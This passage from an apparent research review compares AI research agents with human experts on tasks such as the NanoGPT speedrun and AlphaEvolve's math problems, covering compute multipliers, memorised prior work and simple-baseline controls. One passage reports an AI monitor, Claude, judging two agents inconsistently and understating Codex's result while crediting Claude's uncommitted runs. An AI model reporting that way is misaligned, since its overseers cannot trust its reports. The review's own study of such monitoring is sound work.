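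We can't calculate an expenditure horizon for autoresearch, because nobody measured what people would have needed to get the same 11% improvement. Human labour would cost about $27,500 at the speedrun's recent price, or about $2,200 at the price METR estimates for the speedrun's early, easy phase. Seven hundred five-minute runs take 58 hours and cost less than $200 at around $3 an hour for an H100. Even with the added cost of running the agent, autoresearch was probably much cheaper than human labour at either price.

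Agents can also sometimes beat heavily optimised human work by a wide margin. Cunningham and Shetty describe a system, TTT-Discover, that made a graphics-processor routine more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

### Agents against 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares AI agents with people while fixing the search compute instead of the money. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and recruited 24 experts with relevant experience. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt at each task set the standard.

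To separate the choice of experiments from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the expert or model under test describe each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100. They then calculated

> compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score / compute the model needed for the same score

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3×, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Computing cost at most $100 in either case. If there is still a budget at which experts would overtake Opus 5.5 on these tasks, it is probably well above $9,000.

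Opus 4.8 took part in both Jaffe and Sherburn's study and METR's, so newer models alone don't explain the contrast in results. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, its multiplier was 0.84×, statistically indistinguishable from the best expert's 1×, for less than $300 an attempt. On the speedrun, it fell behind people after $3,300. The studies differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably arises because nobody had worked on the new tasks before, so they still had plenty of easy improvements.

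Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups by where their ideas came from, using an AI model to search the literature for precedents. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones included a part that didn't exist in the literature. Most submissions were tuned in runs with multipliers below 0.5× and composed in runs above that.

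None of the agents' submissions counted as invented, nor did any of the roughly 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions included no inventions either, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. On these tasks, both people and agents made progress by choosing and combining prior work, and the best agent needed less search compute to do it. The tasks are weak evidence about who would be better at inventing, because 40 hours on one processor gave neither group much need or opportunity for it.

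Since December 2025, the models' speed has improved much faster than their final results. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since then, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. In terms of the apple-picking model, this suggests that agents' search rate is rising faster than their reach, although a final score after a fixed 40 hours reflects both.

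All the tasks have a clear score that is quick to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12× to 0.54×. The drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts also never attempted this harder version, so the gap between them and the model might have stayed the same.

### What newer models have changed

The models in METR's July runs are no longer the best. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities were still improving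 exponentially.

The older numbers therefore need replacing. In 2024, people overtook agents after eight hours, but that may no longer be true. The $3,300 figure is a measurement of Opus 4.8 on one program rather than a limit on what agents can do. The July result that two models found nothing is now mainly of historical interest.

The warning about noise still applies. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a more recent model than any in METR's runs, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The starting point also still affects results, because it matters as long as there is any limit on what an agent can achieve.

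Agents also remain weaker than people where success is hard to score. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early results from InnovationEval. So the claim that agents fall behind people on large budgets has weakened much more for well-defined optimisation than for deciding what to optimise.

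### Would a better set-up help?

One objection to the speedrun result is that METR's *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working, wasted money. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents always had 32 processors available and used them freely. METR agrees that a better harness would be much cheaper.

However, lower costs would barely move the horizon. People would need $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's total gain of 1.5%, so even if the agent had been free, they would have caught up at $3,750 instead of $3,300. A cheaper harness would matter much more for the money saved. Cutting the agent's cost from $10,000 to $500 would turn it from a bad deal into a good one, because people could make the same gain for $3,750.

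A harness would have to help the agent find more to raise the horizon substantially, and there is a little evidence that this is possible. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a harness that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. The model searched the literature more widely and often wrote down predictions before seeing the results. Its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold at a 53% higher cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the harness may not have helped. In another test, letting Opus 4.8 write and run its own code made no clear difference to its multiplier and roughly halved the cost.

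### People working with agents

Comparing agents with people also leaves out people working with an AI assistant, which is how most researchers now work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning program. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

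Since both groups had an assistant, this comparison measures the value of a better assistant. It doesn't show how either group would compare with people working alone or with Fable 5 working alone. METR notes elsewhere that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it.

Forecasts depend on whether AI works as an autonomous agent or as an assistant. In the apple-picking model, an autonomous agent produces a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old rate. An assistant raises the human rate for as long as people use it. Assistance also makes autonomous runs less worthwhile. In the worked example, if assistance doubles the human rate from 1 to 2, the switch point falls from 0.22 units to 0.14, and the agent should stop with 62.5% of the improvements left instead of 56%.

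### If the agents' reach keeps rising

The strongest reason to doubt that agents will run out of improvements is that developers keep releasing better agents. Suppose the agent in the worked example has stopped at its switch point, and a new model can reach 60% of the original improvements instead of 50%. Running the new model to its own switch point cuts the share of improvements left from 56% to 44%, for a bit over half of what the first agent spent. If new models arrive every few months, a series of such jumps could look like smooth, rapid progress.

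Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to agents that work on AI itself, whose improvements raise the reach of the next generation. Let f be the density of improvements just above the current reach, and β the amount each one adds to the next model's reach. A small rise in reach, δ, exposes f × δ new improvements, which raise the next model's reach by β × f × δ. Progress sustains itself without human help if β × f is greater than 1, and fades if it is less. Nobody has measured either quantity, and f could change sharply at different heights on the tree.

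METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. Its main estimate, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

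This is hard to reconcile with agents that soon exhaust what they can reach and then make no further progress until people catch up. It is consistent with agents whose reach is growing rapidly, but also with assistants that make researchers faster, and the published estimate combines the two. Outsiders also can't check the evidence METR found most informative.

A more direct test would run a series of models on one program, with each starting where the last had stopped improving it. Each older model should also get a second turn, to confirm that it could find nothing more. If each new model gained at least as much as the one before, the models' ability to find improvements would be growing faster than the improvements ran out. The test would need a program whose later improvements the newer models had never seen, which rules out most public contests.

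## Testing AI agents with prior work withheld

An AI agent can know about an existing improvement because it looked the improvement up while working, because the experimenters included it in the starting program or instructions, or because the model remembers it from training. The leaderboard shows the same result in all three cases.

An experimenter can measure how much an agent relies on prior work by running it twice on the same task with the same budget, once with access to earlier solutions and once without. Suppose the agent makes a program 1.20 times as fast with access and 1.05 times as fast without. The logarithm of 1.05 is 27% of the logarithm of 1.20, so access accounts for the other 73% of the gain. Some of the 27% may also come from prior work, because an agent without an internet connection can still use what it learned in training.

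### Rebuilding known improvements from hints

An early experiment of this kind varied what the agent was given. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the NanoGPT speedrun's early records into 19 tasks. Each task starts from one record's program, and the agent tries to match the next record. It gets either no hint or some combination of pseudocode for the change, a description in words and a short mock paper. The score is

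> fraction of speedup recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record takes 300 seconds and the new one 240, an agent that gets down to 270 has recovered half the speedup.

The researchers tested four models with five search methods, in 6,840 runs that averaged about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering about 40% with pseudocode and up to 46% with all three kinds of hint. Even with a full description of the answer, agents missed over half of the human speedup.

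More information sometimes lowered the agents' scores. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. One record relied on FlexAttention, which PyTorch may have released after the models' training data ended. When the researchers supplied documentation for FlexAttention, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%.

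Mistakes also accumulated. In a separate test, o3-mini had all the hints but had to build each record on its own version of the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speedup.

Current models are much better programmers than the ones tested, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark's answers are also all public, and a model trained on them can solve the tasks without the hints. Zhao and colleagues saw little sign of this in their results, since the agents did so badly, but expected it to matter more as scores rose.

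### What the models remember

METR ran into this problem in 2026, when it started agents from record 12, a five-minute program from November 2024. It asked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about recent speedrun records, and both could name specific ones after record 12. During a run, Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and chose value embeddings, extra tables of parameters that a human entrant had added in record 14.

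GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but it made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR found it hard to tell whether the model had remembered the changes or worked them out, and it left all these runs out of its results.

The runs METR used started from record 78. Only Opus 4.8 had training data from after that record, and it showed no knowledge of later records when asked.

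That is good evidence against contamination, though a model may use something it has read without being able to recall it when asked. A model can also know the paper behind a record without knowing the record. Another check would compare how well an agent rebuilds improvements from before and after its training data ends. If it did much better on the older ones, memory would be a likely explanation, though the older improvements may also be easier. Zhao and colleagues found that agents did worse on later records, which fits both explanations.

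### Agents that could read the leaderboard

The speedrun also has a more restricted *optimizer track*. The target loss is still 3.28, but entrants can change only the optimizer, the initialisation (the model's starting parameters), the schedules and a few related settings. The architecture and data stay fixed. The score is the number of training steps (parameter updates) needed to reach the target, so it doesn't depend on how fast the code or the optimizer runs. Entrants must still show statistically that they didn't reach the target by luck.

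*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents working on this track for two weeks, ending in mid-May. One was Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and the other was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. They carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 processor time. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules, redirect an agent or restart it.

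According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the reference version of Muon reaches the target in 3,500 steps, and the best public record was 3,225 when the agents began. People had lowered the record to 2,990 by the time Claude reached 2,930 and Codex reached 2,950.

Both agents could read the contest's past records and its pull requests, which are entrants' proposed changes to the shared code. The logs show that Claude found a method called NorMuon in the main speedrun's programs and a close relative, MuonEq, through the pull requests. Claude found a third method, Contra-Muon, only because it had stopped working and downloaded the newest submissions when someone restarted it. Contra-Muon went into the 2,930-step program.

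In posts collected on Trendshift's *PrimeIntellect-ai/experiments-autonomous-speedrunning*, the critic vvvincent_c called the results "overblown and pretty misleading" and argued that nearly all the improvements came from copying human records and open pull requests. The critic also pointed out that the instructions for the final session told Codex to fetch four particular human submissions and start from them. Bakouch (2026), who worked on the experiment, confirms in his talk about it, *the era of (auto) research*, that the team started this session because people had overtaken the agents, and that it told the agents to build on recent human records.

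The numbers mostly support the critic. Human records account for 79% of the log gain from 3,225 steps to 2,930, and the agents' final improvement, from 2,990 steps, accounts for 21%. People may also deserve credit for some of that 21%, since the agents could use submissions that the organisers hadn't yet accepted. But Claude itself saved about 20 of the last 60 steps by removing parts of its program that made results worse and readjusting the settings. Bakouch also says the agents were ahead of the human record for most of the experiment, which they couldn't have achieved just by copying it.

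### Requiring every idea to be new

Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer just recombine ideas from the leaderboard, published papers and their own earlier runs. Neither agent improved on the baseline.

The novelty check made this test harder than withholding prior work, because it also ruled out combining remembered methods, which an agent can still do without internet access. Most of the human progress in the main speedrun would have failed such a check, since METR classed only 14% of the log gain there as invention. Nobody has tested human entrants under the same rule.

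Some of the agents' ideas may also have been better than their results suggested. Prime Intellect noticed that the agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when much of the improvement can still be to come. Either mistake can make a good method look bad, and the company wasn't convinced that every abandoned direction was a bad one.

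A weak baseline causes the opposite error. The dataset *autoresearch novelty bench* lists Trust-Region Muon, an idea from the novelty session, as "improved". It reached a loss of 3.2724 in 3,375 steps, compared with 3,500 steps for the reference Muon, but a better-tuned Muon on the leaderboard needs only 3,250. The new mechanism may therefore offer no gain beyond what ordinary tuning can achieve.

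### Agents without the internet

In August 2026, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track. Each run used eight H200s. An agent could see its own working directory, the data and the installed software, and its only outside connection was to the model. To claim a record, it had to train its program eight times with fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, a threshold it would meet by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

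The agents started from the tuned version of Muon, which needs 3,290 steps under this stricter test. They also inherited the knowledge that a better method existed, which gave them reason to keep searching.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 2,726 steps. The human record was 2,600, from a pull request that was still open, so Fable 5 closed 564 of the 690 steps between the baseline and the record, or 81.7%. On a log scale the share is 80%. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the full results, including these:

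| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 185 | 1.1 |

The best results overstate how well the models typically perform, because the company started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's first-day lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 could easily be chance. Its much larger final lead comes partly from running three times as long. But its first-day lead of 224 steps over GPT-5.5 is too large to be explained by chance.

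None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, the winning ingredients all resembled methods already in the literature, and almost every model found the same ones.

### Execution made the difference

If the models had similar ideas, something else must explain why they performed differently. Prime Intellect attributes the difference mainly to how the models tested ideas and interpreted the results. The number of experiments alone doesn't explain it, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 and closed less of the gap.

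Most changes on this track save only a few steps, so an agent has to detect small effects in noisy data. The instructions gave a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top. In 42, it also found that training the same program twice with the same random seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order.

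The variation between runs with the same seed is much smaller than the variation between seeds, and an agent can exploit this. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss between seeds and r the standard deviation between repeats with one seed. For the difference between two programs, each run once, the variance is

> with different seeds: 2(s² + r²)
>
> with a shared seed: 2r²

The second formula assumes that a lucky seed helps both programs equally. If r is a third of s, sharing the seed cuts the variance tenfold, so one pair of runs gives as much information as ten pairs with different seeds.

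Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after a single run or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalisation method because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the program had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made the program worse alone but improved it together.

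Some agents also did small calculations before starting a training run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, recalculated the three constants in Muon's iteration. The usual constants make the strengths of different directions only roughly equal, while the new ones brought them within 0.1% of 1 in high-precision arithmetic. The calculation was careful and may well have been original, but training got slightly worse, with a loss of 3.2890 instead of 3.2868, so the agent dropped the idea.

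These results change what counts as inheriting an idea, because knowledge of prior work was worth much more to an agent that could test it properly. In the 2025 benchmark, agents had descriptions of the right changes and still couldn't make most of them work. In August 2026, the best agents recovered most of a similar kind of gap without any descriptions.

### How much did access matter?

GPT-5.5 took part in both of the company's experiments, running in Codex each time. It reached 2,950 steps in May with access to human submissions and 3,234 in August without. The 284-step difference may not be due to access alone, because the May result came after several long sessions with human help, while the August run lasted about a day. Early in the May experiment, GPT-5.5 had access to the public records but got no lower than 3,296 steps before it exchanged notes with Claude.

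A comparison across models suggests the opposite. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in August without the internet, matching the record that Opus 4.7 had set in May with help from human submissions. Newer models may no longer need those submissions, or their training data may have included them. Prime Intellect notes that the models' training data ended at different dates, so some could recall papers that were missing from others' training data. The August ranking therefore reflects both research skill and how recent each model's training data was.

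In July, Bakouch described a plan to test agents at three levels of access to prior work: none, research papers only, and everything including the latest human records. That would be much closer to the experiment needed to answer this question, but the August report covers only the first level. The evidence on whether access to papers helps is mixed so far. Bakouch says that in preliminary runs Claude found a paper no other model had found, and that this paper led to the best result. But the August report says that agents were slightly more creative when they couldn't search papers.

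Even a well-controlled comparison would measure the net effect of access to prior work, including any distraction it causes. An agent that spends its time copying leaderboard entries may miss something it would have found on its own.

Other tests without the internet have given much lower scores. In NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two benchmarks differ in their models, tasks and time limits, so their scores don't show which of these matters most.

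### Who decides whether an idea is new?

An agent is a poor judge of its own novelty. The write-up of Trust-Region Muon begins with a check of the agent's own folder of ideas, which was still empty. AI models can also be biased judges of each other. In the May experiment, Prime Intellect used Claude to monitor both agents. The monitor credited Codex with 3,027 steps when Codex had a valid result at 2,949. It had skipped a run that Codex hadn't yet committed to the shared record, but counted Claude's uncommitted runs elsewhere in the same answer.

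Researchers can also overrate their own systems. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) reports that AI models produced novel algorithmic ideas while working on the main speedrun. The system has a model rewrite a program, tests the result and uses the better versions as starting points, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. Starting from the leading program of August 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced about 900 variants and cut the training time by 1.4%, from 175.2 seconds to 172.68.

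The main change behind that gain was storing the large matrices handled by Muon at lower precision, a standard way to save time. The two ideas the researchers present as novel came from other models. GPT-5 proposed having every part of an attention layer process a small shared section of the text, with the rest divided among the parts. Gemini 2.5 proposed predicting how difficult each token is and giving harder ones more computation. Both programs ran without crashing, but Jin and colleagues don't report a speedup from either, and they describe the ideas as "not groundbreaking by themselves". They don't describe a search for earlier versions of the ideas.

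Their experiment does offer some evidence that asking for novelty can help. After the first 20 rounds, they had the model sketch a creative idea before writing code. Many more programs failed, but those that worked were faster, and the researchers considered this step important for beating the record. However, the later programs also had better starting points, so the new instructions may not explain all of the speedup.

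The lack of new methods on the optimizer track doesn't show that AI systems can't invent. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the cause is the contest or the models. The track rewards any change that saves a few steps, and known methods still offer many such changes. A new optimizer may also need a lot of tuning before it beats a well-tuned old one, so an agent guided by the score will tend to abandon it.

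Bakouch had expected the agents to invent new optimizers, since he thinks human researchers can do so in days or weeks. People did submit methods with new names during the May experiment, including Contra-Muon. But Contra-Muon is a variation on Muon, so a strict judge might class it as an adaptation, like the agents' changes.

A fair comparison would have optimizer specialists judge human and AI submissions together without knowing which were which. For each submission, they would name the closest precedent and say what had changed, so that others could check their judgments. Specialists may also know of approaches that were tried but never published, which a literature search would miss. The search would have to cover code and open pull requests as well as papers, because speedrun ideas often circulate as code first. If the specialists found close precedents for nearly all the human submissions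 too, the lack of novelty would reflect the contest more than the agents.

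## Testing AI discoveries against simple search and standard solvers

Withholding prior work from an agent shows how much of a gain came from that work, but not whether the agent needed an elaborate search method. A much simpler method might have found the same thing with the same language model and money.

A control experiment can test this. The experimenter keeps the problem statement and the search compute fixed, replaces the new system with something simpler, and measures how much of the gain survives:

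> surviving share = log gain of the simple method / log gain of the new system

Suppose a new system makes a program 1.5 times as fast. For the same cost, keeping the best of a thousand independent attempts by the language model makes it 1.4 times as fast. On a log scale, this simpler method achieves 83% of the speedup, so only the other 17% depends on the new search method. The 83% comes from the way someone posed the problem, the language model, or the amount of computation. Separating these takes further runs that change one of them at a time.

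### How AlphaEvolve works

Several of these controls concern Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the best-scoring ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best join the pool.

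On most mathematical problems, these programs search for an answer instead of writing one down directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain that each program has a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates with little compute. Much of the work is ordinary numerical optimisation.

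In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counts 13 mathematical problems, out of more than 50, on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also packed 11 hexagons into a smaller hexagon than anyone had before, and found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the matrix result took 15 successive changes to an optimisation program.

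### Random sampling on the same budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two methods much simpler than evolutionary search. The first asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in rounds of 20 programs and starts again after ten rounds. From the second round on, the prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on, so both lack the selection step of evolutionary search.

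AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the researchers compared their baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type, and one of its developers helped with the runs. Each method had $20 of model calls per problem and a similar prompt with little expert knowledge. On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. The results changed little when the researchers counted programs tested instead of dollars. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and the average ranks of ShinkaEvolve (1.89) and sampling in rounds (1.83) are nearly equal.

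Four of the nine problems show how uneven the results were:

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| 16 points, squared ratio of longest to shortest distance (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
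| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds scored better than ShinkaEvolve on the sphere problem, but both results were far below what people had already achieved. The same is true of three of the six cases where sampling in rounds won or tied.

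Sampling in rounds matched AlphaEvolve on four problems and did worse on five. In the four, the answer is a fixed-length list of 3 to 78 numbers. In the other five, the answer can be very long, and neither baseline reached even the record from before AlphaEvolve. The comparison is rough because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, which would favor it, but used older Gemini models, which would favor the baselines.

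Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on designing *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers, for competition mathematics. The search systems chose scaffolds by their scores on only 90 question attempts, so they often picked ones that had scored well by luck. On retesting, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was about as likely to lose to the one from independent sampling as to beat it. A hand-written scaffold that asks the same question ten times and takes the most common answer did at least as well as either. In a separate test on ten data-science competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six.

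### The formulation and the prompt

One of the nine problems asks for a function that, together with its Fourier transform, stops being negative as close to zero as possible. AlphaEvolve used an existing formulation, which builds the function from a few standard polynomials, and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, the results were:

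| | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing formulation | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| New formulation | 0.3482 | 0.3482 | 0.3482 |

A new formulation designed by people improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had, and the choice of search method made no difference. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that designing a good search space is the main difficulty in problems like these. However, they demonstrated this on only one problem, where the search was easy enough for every method to reach the same answer.

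Knowledge in the prompt can have a similar effect. Independent sampling did badly on the 26 circles until the researchers gave it a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres. It then matched ShinkaEvolve's result after 1,000 programs. But when ShinkaEvolve started from a bad hint, a program that places the circles in rings, two of three runs ended with worse packings than it found when starting from almost nothing.

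The search method matters in some tests. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports an evolutionary system that outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But these comparisons were between elaborate systems, so they don't show how much better any of them is than plain sampling.

A control can also replace only part of a run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their numerical constants, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from partway through reached 0.886. On mathematical problems, the later rounds therefore mostly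 achieved what ordinary tuning could have done, although the structure being tuned came from the earlier rounds.

### Solvers that already existed

A different control removes the language model altogether. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, wrote three types of problem from AlphaEvolve's list as *nonlinear programs*, which ask for the best values of some quantities subject to equations and inequalities. For packing circles into a square, the quantities are each circle's centre (x, y) and radius r:

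> maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ
>
> subject to (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles

Further inequalities keep every circle inside the square. The researchers gave such programs to two general-purpose solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP, without modifying either. Lower is better in all of these results:

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
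|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon holding 11 unit hexagons | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9249 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9417 |
| 16 points, squared ratio of longest to shortest distance | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |

Standard solvers achieved at least AlphaEvolve's full gain in each case. With 11 hexagons, their improvement over the old record was about 40% larger than AlphaEvolve's. The hexagon runs used default settings and often took minutes.

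Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the other three help develop SCIP. These ties are a reason to be careful about the choice of problems, since all three types have compact formulations that suit solvers. The ties don't cast doubt on the packings, which passed AlphaEvolve's own checking code. The hexagon formulation also took expertise, because it needs extra variables for each pair of hexagons to certify that they don't overlap. An AlphaEvolve user only has to write code that checks for overlaps.

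One of the reported improvements was also out of date. For 32 circles in a square, Berthold and colleagues compare their total of 2.93957 with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. A later version of AlphaEvolve had already reached 2.939572, according to a table in Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues' *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026).

AI search and standard software also overlap. Berthold and colleagues note that when OpenEvolve worked on the 26 circles, it eventually wrote a program that called an existing optimisation routine from SciPy, a free scientific library. The language model's role was to choose a tool and set up the problem for it, which is also what the human researchers did.

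### The reply from ImprovEvolve

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, answered the solver results by combining the two approaches. Instead of a whole search program, their language model evolves three functions. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it. A fixed procedure called basin-hopping, which dates from 1997, then disturbs and improves the arrangement over and over, keeping only changes that help. The researchers evolved the functions for 11 hexagons and reused them for other numbers:

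| Hexagons | Solvers | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve after human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2690 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 15 | 4.4477 | 4.4473 | 4.4473 |
| 16 | 4.5279 | 4.5275 | 4.5275 |
| 17 | 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

On its own, ImprovEvolve narrowly beat the solvers in four cases and lost in three. An expert's edits turned those three losses into a tie and two wins. One edit replaced the program's optimisation routine with the SciPy routine that OpenEvolve had chosen. The comparison didn't use equal computing, since evolving the functions took about ten hours and the researchers then ran them with a larger budget on a graphics processor.

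In another, better-controlled comparison, Kravatskiy and colleagues ran ImprovEvolve and an ordinary evolutionary system, GigaEvo, three times each under identical conditions. For 11 hexagons, the average side length was 3.9309 with GigaEvo and 3.9261 with ImprovEvolve. GigaEvo, which lacks the three-function design, therefore achieved 72% of ImprovEvolve's gain over the record before AlphaEvolve.

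The reported p-values are 0.0086 for the hexagons and 0.0493 for a second problem. Recalculating them from the published averages shows that both are one-sided. A two-sided test would roughly double them, so only the hexagon result would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

### What AlphaEvolve's users say

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. They see its main advantage as scale, because they usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem and could work through many without an expert supervising each one. They say it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

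They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, they asked for the smallest possible set of a certain type in a finite grid, and AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction. They then gave it a single fact from prior work, that a set of the best known size existed. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that size, apart from minor terms.

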